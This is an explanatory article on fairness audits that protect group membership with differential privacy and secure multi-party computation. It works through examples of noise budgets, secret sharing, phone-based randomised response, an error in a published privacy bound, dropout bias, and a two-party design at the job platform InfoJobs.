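# Differential privacy and secure multi-party computation for fairness auditing: privacy guarantees, communication cost and client dropout

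## What a fairness audit computes and what the two kinds of protection promise

A fairness audit measures how a decision system treats different groups of people, such as whether a hiring model recommends women as often as men, or whether a credit model turns down good borrowers from one ethnic group more often than from another. The auditor therefore needs to know each person's group membership, meaning their value for a protected attribute such as sex, ethnicity or disability. Collecting this information can produce a list of the members of a minority that the audit is meant to protect. Many people would rather not disclose their group membership, and privacy law often protects it.

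Differential privacy adds random noise, sized so that a published result looks much the same whatever any one person's data was. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a branch of cryptography that lets several parties compute a result together from data that none of them can read. The two protect against different things, and several systems built for fairness audits combine them.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) explains that leaving the protected attribute out of the data, known as "fairness through unawareness", fails because other features predict the attribute. A model without an ethnicity column can still discriminate by postcode, and an auditor who also lacks that column will not detect it.

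### Eight counts

Most group fairness audits are based on counting. Suppose an employer used a model to screen 90 applicants, 60 from group A and 30 from group B, and the auditor can establish which of them had the skills for the job. The auditor can then sort the applicants into eight cells using three two-valued facts about each one (group, qualified, hired).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
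| Qualified, hired | 28 | 7 |
| Qualified, not hired | 12 | 3 |
| Not qualified, hired | 2 | 5 |
| Not qualified, not hired | 18 | 15 |

Demographic parity holds when the employer hires from both groups at the same rate, whatever the applicants' qualifications, that is, when Pr(hired | A) = Pr(hired | B). Here the employer hired 28 + 2 = 30 of the 60 people in group A, or 50%, and 7 + 5 = 12 of the 30 in group B, or 40%. The gap is 10 percentage points. Some auditors use the ratio instead, 40/50 = 0.8, which is exactly the threshold for disparate impact under the "80% rule" in the legal literature.

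Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires equal hiring rates among qualified people: Pr(hired | qualified, A) = Pr(hired | qualified, B). The employer hired 28 of the 40 qualified people in group A and 7 of the 10 in group B, so both rates are 70% and the gap is zero. Equalized odds, a stricter criterion from the same paper, also requires equal rates among unqualified people. The employer hired 2 of 20 unqualified people in group A and 5 of 20 in group B, so the 90 decisions satisfy equal opportunity but not the other two criteria.

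Researchers disagree about which test an auditor should use. Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, consider demographic parity seriously flawed. An employer can satisfy it by hiring qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other at the same rate. If the groups differ in the outcome the model predicts, even a perfect predictor fails the test. Equal opportunity has a weakness too, because it requires a reliable record of who was qualified, and that record rarely exists for people the employer rejected.

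Hardt and colleagues call the criteria "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint distribution of group, true outcome and decision. For privacy, this shared property matters more than the dispute. When all three variables are binary, the auditor needs only eight counts, one for each combination of values, and does not have to read a CV or inspect the model. Each applicant adds 1 to one count and 0 to the other seven, so any method for summing numbers without revealing the individual values can perform most of an audit's computation.

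Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside, reasoning that reasonably balanced data gives very accurate estimates. Sampling error can't be ignored in a small audit. Group B has ten qualified applicants, so one different decision would move its rate from 70% to 80%, even before any noise is added for privacy.

### When no single organisation holds the data

In the hiring example, one employer could hold all 90 rows. In other settings, the rows are spread across thousands of phones or a dozen hospitals. Federated learning trains one model across such clients while each keeps its raw data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical round. A server selects some clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains the model further on its own data and sends back an update, a list of changes to the model's parameters.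 The server, here called the aggregator, combines the updates into a new model and starts the next round.

In what the survey calls the cross-silo setting, the clients are typically 2 to 100 organisations with dependable connections. In the cross-device setting, they are phones or other devices, up to ten billion of them. The server might pick 50 to 5,000 for a round, and 5% or more of those are expected to fail before the round ends because a battery runs low or a connection drops.

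Phones pose a special difficulty for an audit because a client in the cross-device setting commonly has a single value of the protected attribute, that of its owner, for all its data (Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues, 2022, *PrivFairFL*). A phone that reports how well the model worked "for women" therefore also reveals its owner's sex. Avent and colleagues stress that basic federated learning, which keeps raw data on the device, carries no formal guarantee of privacy. They note that an aggregator with the previous model and one client's update can in some cases infer a training example.

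### Differential privacy

Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. It is a property that a procedure for releasing results either has or lacks, and many different procedures have it. Let M be a randomised procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's data. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

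Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, changing one person's data can make an output at most 1.11 times as likely. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is almost no guarantee. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US standards institute NIST, reports a consensus that ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, but also that many deployments have used values up to 20. A common relaxation adds a small number δ to the right-hand side. δ must be very small, because a procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's full record satisfies the relaxed definition once δ exceeds 1/n.

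The standard way to protect a count is to add Laplace noise, a random error whose distribution peaks sharply at zero and whose scale is the sensitivity divided by ε. Sensitivity is the most that one person can change the result. One applicant changes a count by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the noisy count is within 3 of the true count 95% of the time. The amount of noise does not depend on the size of the dataset. If group B has 30 applicants, an error of 3 hires shifts its hiring rate by 10 points, as much as the gap the auditor was looking for. With 3,000 applicants, the same error shifts the rate by a tenth of a point. This is a problem for audits because they often concern the smaller group. When NIST released the final guidelines in March 2025, the institute's Gary Howarth warned that small groups stand out more and may need more noise.

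*Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) describes two meanings of "differ in one person's data". D′ may lack the person entirely, or it may include the person with different data. The second meaning usually fits a fairness audit better, because an employer already knows who applied and the secret is each person's group. Moving a person from group A to group B lowers one cell of the table by 1 and raises another by 1, so publishing all eight counts under this meaning requires Laplace noise of scale 2/ε, twice the scale needed for a single count.

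Differential privacy does not hide facts about groups. Fioretto and colleagues describe a smoker who takes part in a study that links smoking to cancer, and whose insurer then raises the smoker's premium. The study would have reached the same conclusion without this smoker, so by their definition it violated nobody's privacy. Likewise, an accurate audit lets anyone estimate how a typical member of group B fares with the employer, which is the audit's purpose.

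The privacy budgets of repeated analyses add up. In Near and Darais's example, ten analyses of the same data at ε = 0.1 each use at most 1 in total. An employer that republished the table every month for the same applicants at ε = 0.5 would have used 6 by the end of the year, and the factor e^ε would have grown from 1.6 to about 400. Privacy weakens because fresh noise averages out, so someone who collects twelve noisy copies of a number can estimate it well. For long series, more refined accounting gives lower totals. Arithmetic on a result that is already noisy uses no budget, so once the eight noisy counts are public, anyone can compute demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds from them without using more.

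Who adds the noise determines whom people must trust and how accurate the audit can be. Suppose the auditor wants a single number at ε = 1, the count of hired applicants in group B, and the true count is 12.

- Under central differential privacy a trusted curator collects everybody's data and adds noise once, to the total. The standard deviation is 1.4. The curator sees everything.
- Under local differential privacy each of the 90 applicants adds noise to a personal 0 or 1 before sending it (randomised response, in which people answer by the toss of a coin, is the oldest way to do it). They need trust nobody. But 90 separate doses of noise accumulate to a standard deviation of about 13, more than the count itself.
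- Under distributed differential privacy each applicant adds a ninetieth of the variance that the curator would have added, so the sum again has a standard deviation of 1.4. A single report now carries noise of about 0.15, through which the 0 or 1 is perfectly legible. The scheme is safe only if the aggregator never sees a single report.

Local noise generally needs about n² clients to match the signal-to-noise ratio that a central curator gets from n, according to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025). That means 8,100 applicants in place of 90. The guide describes this approach as currently impractical for protecting a device's entire contribution to model training. The same noise also has a different ε in each setting, so a reported ε is hard to interpret unless its setting is stated. If each of n people adds noise worth a local budget of ε, the combined result has a central budget of only about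 ε/√n, according to *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025).

*Private Federated Statistics in an Interactive Setting* (McMillan, Javidbakht and colleagues, 2022), from Apple, describes a middle course. Each device adds enough noise for a modest local guarantee, and an aggregation protocol then shows the server only the sum. With ε = 3 on the device, the guarantee for the sum improves to ε = 1 or better (with δ at one in a million) once more than about 1,000 devices take part. If too few take part, the protocol withholds the sum.

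### Computing on shares

Both the distributed form and Apple's design need a way to add up individual reports without anyone reading them, and MPC provides one. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) defines its purpose as letting data owners who trust neither one another nor any outsider compute an agreed function of their private inputs. Andrew Yao proposed the idea in the early 1980s, and it remained mostly theoretical for two decades. One early practical use was a fairness audit for the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which wanted to compare pay by gender and ethnicity across the city's employers. The employers supported the project but would not share salary data directly, so Boston University researchers built a web tool that combined the figures under MPC, which allowed the council to produce its report.

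Secret sharing is at the core of many such protocols. A small example has three people and two servers. Each person in group B has the label 1, and each person in group A has the label 0. All arithmetic is modulo 10, so only the last digit of a sum matters.

| | Label | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Ben | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Chloe | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Total, modulo 10 | 2 | 9 | 3 |

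Ana's label is 1 because she belongs to group B; members of group A have the label 0. Her phone sends a random digit, 7, to server 1. It sends server 2 the digit that makes the last digit of the sum equal her label, which here is 4 because 7 + 4 = 11. The operator of server 2 learns nothing from the 4, because it would have been just as likely if Ana were in group A, where it would appear whenever the first digit was 6. The servers combine their totals only after each has added up the digits it received from all three people. The combined total is 9 + 3 = 12, and its last digit shows that two of the three people belong to group B. Neither server ever held a label. The modulus, here 10, has to exceed any possible count, or the count wraps round. For example, twelve members of group B would also give 2. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) proposes this kind of split for hiring audits, with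 one share held by the organisation that runs the hiring system and the other by a third party.

A value can also be split into more than two shares, and the number needed to reconstruct it can vary. In what Evans and colleagues call a (t, n) scheme, a value is split into n shares. Any t of them are enough to reconstruct the value, but t − 1 reveal nothing about it. The example above is a (2, 2) scheme.

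Each server can add shared values on its own, but the servers have to exchange messages to multiply two shared values. Pentyala and colleagues build on this distinction. The amount of communication an audit needs therefore depends on how much of it is secret. If the servers may know whom the employer hired, they add up only those people's label shares, and the total is the number of hires from group B. If the hiring decisions are secret too, the servers must multiply a decision by a label for every applicant.

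Whether this is secure depends on how the parties behave. A semi-honest party, also called honest-but-curious, follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. Evans and colleagues justify this assumption with the example of a participant whom everyone trusts to act honestly but who cannot rule out a later break-in to its storage. A malicious party may also depart from the protocol. The operator of server 1 could add 8 to its total, and the audit would then report no members of group B (7 + 3 = 10, last digit 0). No one's label would leak, but the result would be false, and a company under audit may well have a motive to falsify it. Some protocols withstand malicious parties, but they require more computation and communication. In a survey of MPC performance, De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) list high overhead, especially in the malicious setting, among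 the reasons why adoption remains limited.

Collusion means that parties pool what they hold. If the operators of the two servers collude, they can add 7 and 4 to recover Ana's label. The arithmetic cannot prevent this, so the applicants have to rely on the two operators staying independent. Attackers of different types can also collude. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) analyses a semi-honest server helped by malicious clients, who pass on the random secrets they had agreed with honest clients.

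### Perfect encryption, exact answers

Cryptographers define the security of MPC by comparison with an imaginary world in which everybody gives their input to an incorruptible third party, who announces only the result. A protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve nothing with it that would be impossible in that world. But the attacker learns the result in both worlds. If Ben and Chloe learn that the exact total is 2, they can subtract their own labels, 0 and 1, and conclude that Ana is in group B, whichever protocol computed the total.

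MPC provides input privacy, which protects the data during the computation, but not output privacy, which protects against what the published result reveals. Fioretto and colleagues illustrate the danger with a company of 25 people that announces an average salary of $500,000, hires one more person, and then announces an average of $505,000. Anyone can work out from the two averages that the new employee earns $630,000.

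The same subtraction works on an audit. Suppose the employer's first audit shows 12 hires among 30 applicants in group B. One more person applies, and the second audit shows 12 hires among 31. MPC worked perfectly in both audits, and nobody saw a single label. Still, anyone who knows that this person was the only new applicant can infer that they belong to group B and did not get the job. If the employer publishes all eight counts, that reader also learns whether the new applicant was qualified. Publishing only percentages helps little, because anyone who knows roughly how many people applied can work out 12 of 30 from 40.0% and 12 of 31 from 38.7%.

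Noise makes it unreliable to infer a newcomer's group by subtracting one audit's count from the next. With Laplace noise at ε = 0.5, the reported number of applicants in group B might be 32 in the first audit and 29 in the second, although the true number rose from 30 to 31. Differential privacy also limits how much an observer can learn about the newcomer from the releases, whatever the attack. Suppose the observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the newcomer belongs to group B. If the releases have a total ε of 0.5 for the newcomer's data, they can multiply the odds by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, which raises the probability to no more than about 62%. At a total ε of 1, the limit is 73%. At 3, it is 95%, which gives the newcomer little protection.

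Central differential privacy, by contrast, protects the published counts but leaves every applicant's group readable to the curator. A breach of the curator's database would expose those groups despite the noise in the counts. If an audit needs both kinds of privacy, the parties can add the noise inside the MPC protocol, before anybody sees a total.

### Three questions for a protected audit

Anyone choosing among such systems needs to know whether somebody can still infer a person's group, how much data the clients and servers must send and how long that takes, and what happens when participants drop out.

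Any claim about what can be inferred must specify the attacker (an outside reader, the aggregator, or an aggregator with colluding clients) and the unit that the noise protects. Record-level protection hides the presence or content of one record, while client-level protection hides everything one client contributes. Near and Darais, who call these event level and user level, give the example of a coffee stand that sold 632 lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. Record-level noise hides whether that customer bought one latte more or fewer, but not that the customer buys an unusually large number.

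If a phone holds 200 records that all carry its owner's group, hiding any one of them hides almost nothing about the owner's group membership. The guarantee extends to several records at once but weakens with each, so a record-level budget of ε = 0.1 becomes ε = 20 for all 200, and the factor e^ε reaches several hundred million. *Differential Privacy as a Perk* (2025) argues for client-level protection in federated learning because the extended guarantee weakens as a client holds more records. Client-level protection usually involves capping how much each client may contribute, and it requires more noise. Pentyala and colleagues use record-level protection instead. Record-level protection may be the sensible choice when the client is a hospital and each patient has one record, since the patients need hiding more than the hospital does. Even if two systems both advertise ε = 1, one can't compare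 their guarantees without knowing whether each protects records or clients.

An audit requires less communication than training because each client sends only about eight numbers, while a model update may contain millions. But phones tend to connect over wi-fi or something slower, and every multiplication of secret values adds traffic between servers. In 2004, the pioneering MPC system Fairplay took over seven seconds to find the median of two lists of ten numbers each, but Evans and colleagues estimate that protocols have since become more than five orders of magnitude faster.

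A client that drops out partway through sending its shares can make the sum wrong. Suppose Chloe's phone delivers its 9 to server 1 but loses its connection before it sends the 2 to server 2. The servers' totals are now 9 and 1, and the audit reports that nobody belongs to group B, when the right answer is two with Chloe and one without her. To avoid this, the servers must agree on which clients' shares all arrived before adding the shares. Schemes in which pairs of clients add random masks that cancel in the sum have a similar problem, because the masks of a missing client's partners no longer cancel. With distributed differential privacy, the damage is less visible. Each missing client's portion of the noise is missing too, so the published count is a little more accurate than it should be and the remaining clients are a little less protected.

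Dropout can also bias the audit. A server that accepts only phones that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi may favor some owners over others, and Avent and colleagues list bias in client selection among the field's open problems. If members of group B more often have old batteries and patchy connections, more of their records will be missing, and even a cryptographic protocol that computes an exact count will compute it from an unrepresentative sample.

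## Randomised answers from phones: measuring a performance gap with local differential privacy

A phone can hide its owner's group with randomised response, a local method Stanley Warner published in 1965 for survey questions people tend to answer evasively.

*Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) describes a way to randomise answers with coin flips. An interviewer asks each person's gender and tells them to flip a coin in secret. On tails they answer truthfully. On heads they flip again, and answer "female" for heads and "male" for tails. A woman therefore answers "female" with probability 3/4, and a man with probability 1/4. The ratio of the two probabilities is 3, so the procedure satisfies differential privacy with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

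A phone can use a random number generator instead of coins, which lets the operator choose any ε. With two groups, the phone reports the true answer with probability p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the other answer otherwise. At ε = 1, p is 0.731.

Suppose 10,000 phones answer at ε = 1, and 4,000 of them answer "group B". If π is the true share of group B, the expected share of "B" answers is 0.731π + 0.269(1 − π). Setting this equal to 0.4 gives

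π = (0.4 − 0.269) / (0.731 − 0.269) ≈ 0.28.

The observed 40% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Dividing by 0.462 roughly doubles that, so the estimate of 28% has a standard error of about one point. With only the 90 job applicants from the earlier example, the standard error would be 11 points.

The aggregator learns much less about any one person. Of the 4,000 phones that answered "B", about 2,070 belong to members of group B and 1,930 to members of group A. Starting from the 28% base rate, the aggregator should therefore put the probability of belonging to group B at about 52% for someone who answered "B" and 13% for someone who answered "A".

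The method extends to k groups. The phone reports the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) and otherwise picks one of the others with equal probability. LinkedIn uses this form in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026). Accuracy falls as k grows. With five ethnic groups at ε = 1, about 40% of phones give the true answer.

### Why the score needs protection as well

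An audit must measure how well a model works for each group, as well as count the group's members. *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure* (Juarez and Korolova, 2022) examines whether a model trained by federated learning works equally well for different groups of phone owners. Its main example is a model that detects a wake word such as "Alexa". When a smart speaker detects the word by mistake, it can upload up to a minute of unrelated speech. If this happens more often to one group, the company records more of that group's private conversations.

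In Juarez and Korolova's design, each phone or speaker tests the finished model on its owner's data and computes one score between −1 and 1. An accuracy of 80%, for example, becomes 0.6. The performance gap is the absolute difference between the mean scores of two groups. Every client counts once, however many records it holds. Juarez and Korolova assume that the aggregator is semi-honest and that secure aggregation, which shows it only the sum of the model updates, keeps it from inferring group membership from those updates.

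If a phone randomises the group but sends the score unchanged, the score leaks information about the group. Suppose the model does badly on 70% of the phones in group B and 20% of those in group A. Then a low score alone raises the probability that the owner belongs to group B from 28% to 58%, more than a randomised answer of "B" does at ε = 1. A low score together with an answer of "B" raises it to 79%. The larger the performance gap between the groups, the more the score reveals.

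An obvious repair is to add independent noise to the score too, but the two privacy budgets then add up. Also, when a phone in group A answers "B" but attaches its real score, that score counts towards group B's average. With equally large groups at ε = 1, this mixing shrinks the apparent gap to 46% of its true size. The aggregator can correct for this, but anyone who compares the raw averages will think the model is fairer than it is.

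An auditor needs to recover the disparity that existed before noise was added. When the data will train a model, however, the noise may be welcome because it weakens the link between group and outcome. Earlier experiments found that classifiers trained on randomised sensitive attributes were fairer, and *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) looks for the way of randomising such an attribute that leaves the least unfairness in a dataset. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) uses randomised attributes to set premiums.

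### Two ways to send a group and a score

Juarez and Korolova's solution is for a phone that gives the wrong group to throw away its real score. In the version based on randomised response, the phone works as follows:

1. It randomises its group with budget ε₁, and keeps the true group with probability a = e^ε₁/(e^ε₁ + 1).
2. If it kept the true group, it rounds its score v to +1 with probability (1 + v)/2 and to −1 otherwise, so that the average is still v. It then keeps that sign with probability b = e^ε₂/(e^ε₂ + 1) and flips it otherwise.
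3. If it changed the group, it ignores the score and picks +1 or −1 with equal probability.
4. It sends the group and the sign.

If an owner is in group B, their phone scores 0.6 and both privacy budgets are 1, the phone sends "B, +1" with probability 47%, "B, −1" with probability 26%, and each of the two "A" pairs with probability 13%.

To estimate group B's mean, the aggregator adds up all the signs that arrived with a "B". Phones really in group A contribute zero on average, because their signs are coin flips. Each phone in group B contributes a(2b − 1)v on average, which is 0.338v when both budgets are 1. The aggregator therefore divides the sum by 0.338 times the number of people in group B.

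It has to estimate that number from the same randomised answers, although Juarez and Korolova's error formula treats it as known. *PCKV* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses an estimated count in a closely related scheme and notes that dividing one unbiased estimate by another introduces a small bias, which disappears as the number of users grows.

The Laplace version treats the group the same way but does not round the score. A phone that kept its true group adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε₂ to the score, since a score can vary by as much as 2. A phone that changed its group replaces the score with zero and adds Laplace noise of scale k/ε₂, where the operator chooses k. At k = 2, both kinds of phone add noise of the same scale.

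In both versions the phone condenses all its records into one score and sends a single pair. The guarantee is therefore client-level.

### An error in the privacy bound

Juarez and Korolova state that the randomised-response version satisfies differential privacy with ε = max(ε₁, ε₂). With both budgets at 1, the total would be 1, as though protecting the score required no additional budget.

A single case refutes this. A phone in group B with a perfect score of 1 sends "B, +1" with probability 0.731 × 0.731 = 0.534. A phone in group A sends the same pair with probability 0.269/2 = 0.134, whatever its score. The first probability is 3.97 times the second, but ε = 1 allows a factor of only 2.72. The actual privacy budget is ln 3.97, or about 1.38.

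The slip is in the appendix. For owners in different groups, the proof correctly arrives at a ratio of

e^ε₁ × 2/(1 + e^−ε₂),

and then states that this is at most e^ε₁. But 2/(1 + e^−ε₂) is never below 1, so the inequality runs the other way. In the appendix to the version published in 2023, Juarez and Korolova repeat the step unchanged.

Gu and colleagues had already derived the right answer. They designed their scheme for data such as film ratings, where both the choice of film and the rating are private, and their second mechanism does the same as the four steps above when each user has exactly one film to report. Its budget is

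ε = max{ε₂, ε₁ + ln[2/(1 + e^−ε₂)]}.

This holds for any number of groups, whereas Juarez and Korolova's proof covers only two. It also confirms that discarding the score is worthwhile, because randomising group and score independently, with a privacy loss of 1 each, would give a total privacy loss of 2.

The Laplace version has a different fault. Juarez and Korolova correctly prove its bound for k = 2, but then choose k to reduce the error, and the published figures match k = ε wherever ε is at least 2/3. At ε = 0.71, a phone that changed its group would add noise of scale 1, and one that kept its group would add noise of scale 2.8. About 3% of the phones that kept their group would then send a number beyond ±10, compared with one in 22,000 of those that changed it. Anyone who sees such a number can be nearly sure that the group reported with it is real. The ratio between these two rates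 grows without limit as the number gets further from zero, so no finite ε describes the protection.

### How many phones an audit needs

Juarez and Korolova calculated the smallest ε that keeps the error in the gap below 0.01 with 99% probability for two groups of equal size. The table compares their figures with corrected ones, which follow from their variance formulas and, for randomised response, from Gu and colleagues' budget rule.

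| Clients | Randomised response, as published | Real budget of those settings | Same accuracy, best split | Laplace, as published | Laplace with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.86 | 2.41 | 2.06 | 2.56 | 2.46 |
| 100 million | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 1 billion | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The published randomised-response settings are as accurate as Juarez and Korolova state, but less private. With ten million clients, an operator who follows them gets ε = 2.41 instead of the expected 1.86. The published settings make ε₁ equal to ε₂, but under the correct rule it is better to give the score the full ε and the group slightly less, ln[(e^ε + 1)/2]. This lowers ε from 2.41 to 2.06 at the same accuracy, which removes most of the excess.

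The main conclusion, that a company with a hundred million clients can measure the gap closely at a budget below 1, still holds. Some companies have more clients than that. Juarez and Korolova cite half a billion active Siri clients and more than a billion installations of Google's Gboard keyboard, both in 2018. They found Laplace noise preferable to randomised response below about ε = 0.31, but with both budgets corrected, randomised response is preferable in all three rows of the table.

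For fewer than ten million clients, the published table gives odd values for randomised response, such as 34.02 for a million. No privacy budget could meet that target under the paper's bound, because rounding each score to +1 or −1 adds its own error. Even without privacy noise, the bound for a million clients cannot fall below 0.02 in the worst case.

The bound is very conservative, however, because it comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution and needs ten standard deviations to reach 99%. The sum of answers from millions of independent phones is very nearly normally distributed, so 2.6 standard deviations are enough. With that figure, randomised response at the best split would need an ε of only about 0.6 at ten million clients and 1.7 at one million.

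Juarez and Korolova's experiment points the same way. They took sensor recordings of 14 people between 66 and 86 years old doing scripted activities, treated each of the 87 sessions as a client, and trained a model to detect when someone was lying down. In the published version, it detected this 89% of the time for men and 72% for women. They then drew ten million synthetic clients from these results and ran each mechanism ten times. With ε₁ = ε₂ = 1, the average error of the randomised-response version was 0.0008, against a bound of 0.0094. (That bound is half what the formula gives for scores from −1 to 1, so these errors are apparently in rates from 0 to 1. An error of 0.01 in the table above would then be half a percentage point of accuracy.)

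This is good evidence that the noise behaves as predicted, and starting with data from 14 people does little to weaken it. The experiment can't show how real phone owners would respond, because every synthetic client answered.

Small groups need far more phones than the table suggests. Juarez and Korolova found that the error rises steeply once a group falls below 1% of clients. This happens because randomisation makes many phones outside the group report that they belong to it. At a total ε of 1 with the best split, about 35% of them do. If the group makes up 1% of clients, only about 2 in 100 of the phones that report membership belong to it. The others contribute zero on average, but their randomisation still adds noise.

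With ten million clients, the standard error of a group's mean score, on a scale from −1 to 1, is about 0.0015 if the group makes up half of the clients, 0.06 if it makes up 1%, and 0.6 if it makes up 0.1%. Audits that combine attributes, for example to study older women from one ethnic minority, quickly reach groups this small.

The figures also cover only one measurement. Juarez and Korolova expect an operator to need at least two, one to find a disparity and another to check whether a remedy worked. The privacy budgets add up, so two rounds at 2.06 come to 4.12, and e^4.12 is more than 60. A phone can store its randomised group and send the same one each time, so that repetition does not average the noise away. But a changed model produces a new score, which needs fresh noise. Comparing means can also miss a problem, because two groups can have the same mean even when the model fails badly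 for some members of one of them.

### One short message, and the phones that never send it

The main strength of this approach is how little communication it needs. In the randomised-response version with two groups, each phone sends two bits, one for the group and one for the sign. Ten million phones send about 2.5 megabytes in total, excluding connection overhead. The phones do not exchange keys or wait for one another, and the only cryptography they need is an ordinary secure connection that stops eavesdroppers from reading the answers. Juarez and Korolova contrast this with MPC, which they consider too demanding for phones and too fragile when clients drop out.

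The method relies on clients following the instructions, as Gu and colleagues explicitly assume. With both budgets at 1, the aggregator multiplies every sign by 1/0.338, or about 3, to correct for the noise. A saboteur whose phone always sends "B, +1" therefore shifts the sum for group B as much as three honest phones with perfect scores would.

If a phone drops out, the aggregator can still add up the answers that arrive. The remaining clients keep the same privacy because each one added all the noise it needed. Juarez and Korolova suggest that operators could replace missing clients with dummies that send random values. This keeps the number of messages constant but adds noise, and the random values contain no information about the missing people.

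The accuracy of the result after dropout depends on which phones drop out. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and the model is 70% accurate on old phones and 90% accurate on new ones in both groups. Old phones make up 20% of group A and 60% of group B, so the true mean accuracies are 86% and 78%, a gap of 8 points. If every new phone answers but only one in four old phones does, the means among the phones that answer are about 89% and 85%, and the gap shrinks to little more than 4 points. The 99% bound does not cover this error, and adding more phones would not reduce it, because it comes from which phones fail to answer.

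The bias arises because phones with low scores answer less often. If members of group B answered less often for reasons unrelated to their scores, their estimated mean would still be right on average. The aggregator would underestimate the group's size and get a noisier result for it. But if it divided by the group's size from a census, the missing answers would count as zeros and distort the mean.

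Phones are unavailable often enough to matter. In the usage traces that *Robust Synchronisation for Federated Learning in The Face of Correlated Device Failure* (2026) analyses, most devices were charging and on wi-fi less than 40% of the time. Owners can also refuse to take part. Juarez and Korolova propose asking them to opt in before their phones send anything about their group, and those who refuse because they distrust the company may well be the people its products serve worst. *FLOSS* (Goetze, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) treats both refusals and slow devices as missing data that can bias a federated model.

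Juarez and Korolova see an advantage in auditing through the existing federated learning system, without recruiting a representative sample. They also acknowledge that their estimates describe only the clients that take part. The advantage therefore holds only if nearly all clients take part, or if those that do resemble the rest.

Survey statisticians correct for this bias by giving more weight to people who were less likely to answer. In the example, each old phone that answers would count four times, and the estimated gap would return to 8 points on average, with somewhat more noise. Morishita (2026), in *Who Trains Matters*, applies this idea to federated training and separates selection into two stages, enrolment and participation. A device can take part only if it is enrolled, for instance because it runs recent software or its owner consented, and an enrolled device may or may not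 answer in a given round. A client's weight is one divided by the product of its probability of being enrolled and its probability of answering once enrolled.

Morishita tested the method on synthetic data with a known answer. Plain averaging produced a model that suited the selected clients instead of the whole population. Correcting only for participation helped, but the remaining error grew as enrolment became more skewed. Correcting for both enrolment and participation came close to the known answer. The experiment concerned model training, but the same reasoning applies to an audit because it also averages over clients. An operator who tracks which phones drop out of each round can still miss people who never installed the app.

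Operators rarely know much about people who never enrolled. As a fallback, Morishita weights the enrolled clients to match known population totals, such as the share of each region or type of device. In the experiment, this removed much of the remaining error when the totals were accurate but became unreliable when they were not. Weighting corrects only for the characteristics that the totals describe, and it cannot make up for missing the oldest phones if none of them can run the software, because there are no answers from them to weight.

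Weighting also reveals information about group membership, because the aggregator has to know which phones are old. In the example, 75% of old phones belong to members of group B, so knowing that a phone is old raises the probability that its owner is in group B from 50% to 75%. A randomised answer of "B" at ε = 1 then raises it to 89%. The privacy guarantee still holds, because it limits only what the answer adds to what the aggregator could already guess from the phone.

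## Two organisations hold shares of each applicant's data: fairness monitoring at InfoJobs

Randomised answers work best when millions of people give them, so an employer checking a single job offer has good reason to prefer MPC, which adds no noise. *Co-designing for Compliance* describes such a system. Computer scientists and lawyers designed it between 2024 and 2025 with staff of InfoJobs, a Spanish job platform with more than 10 million candidates. The work was part of FINDHR, an EU-funded project on discrimination in algorithmic hiring.

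### One applicant's label

The hiring company holds the applications, the rankings and the decisions. An independent third party, such as a research centre or a non-profit, collects the sensitive attributes. Suppose Marta applies for a job and belongs to group B. Group A has the code 0 and group B has the code 1, and all arithmetic is modulo 11.

1. The company's website redirects Marta to a page run by the third party and passes on a pseudonymous identifier, under which both organisations will file her record.
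2. Marta enters her group, and the third party encodes it as 1.
3. The third party draws a random number, say 6. It sends the company 1 + 6 = 7 and keeps −6, which is 5 modulo 11.
4. It deletes the label. The two shares still determine it, because 7 + 5 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1.

Luis applies for the same job but declines to give his group. The third party assigns him the dummy value −1, which is 10 modulo 11, and splits it in the same way. If it draws 8, the company receives 10 + 8 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11, and the third party keeps 3. The company holds a 7 for both applicants, so it cannot tell a member of group B from somebody who refused. This matters because applicants may fear that refusing will count against them.

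In the earlier example, Ana's phone split her label, so no server ever held it. Here the third party reads Marta's answer before splitting it and also knows that Luis refused. Applicants therefore have to trust the third party to delete their answers. Splitting the label in the applicant's own browser would remove most of this exposure.

To compute a metric, the two organisations must count the labels that equal 1 without opening any of them, which they do with a secure equality test. One standard method uses the fact that, modulo a prime p, any number other than zero gives 1 when raised to the power p − 1. The expression 1 − (label − 1)^10 modulo 11 is therefore 1 for members of group B and 0 for everyone else, including people who declined. The organisations evaluate it on shares, so the answer also stays in shares. Each evaluation takes four secure multiplications, and more with the larger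 modulus that a real system needs.

Adding up the results gives the number of applicants from group B. Multiplying each result by the hiring decision before adding gives the number of hires from that group. For a combined group, such as older women, the organisations multiply the results of two tests. The paper treats hiring decisions as public numbers. This avoids one secure multiplication per applicant, but works only if the third party also learns the decisions under pseudonyms.

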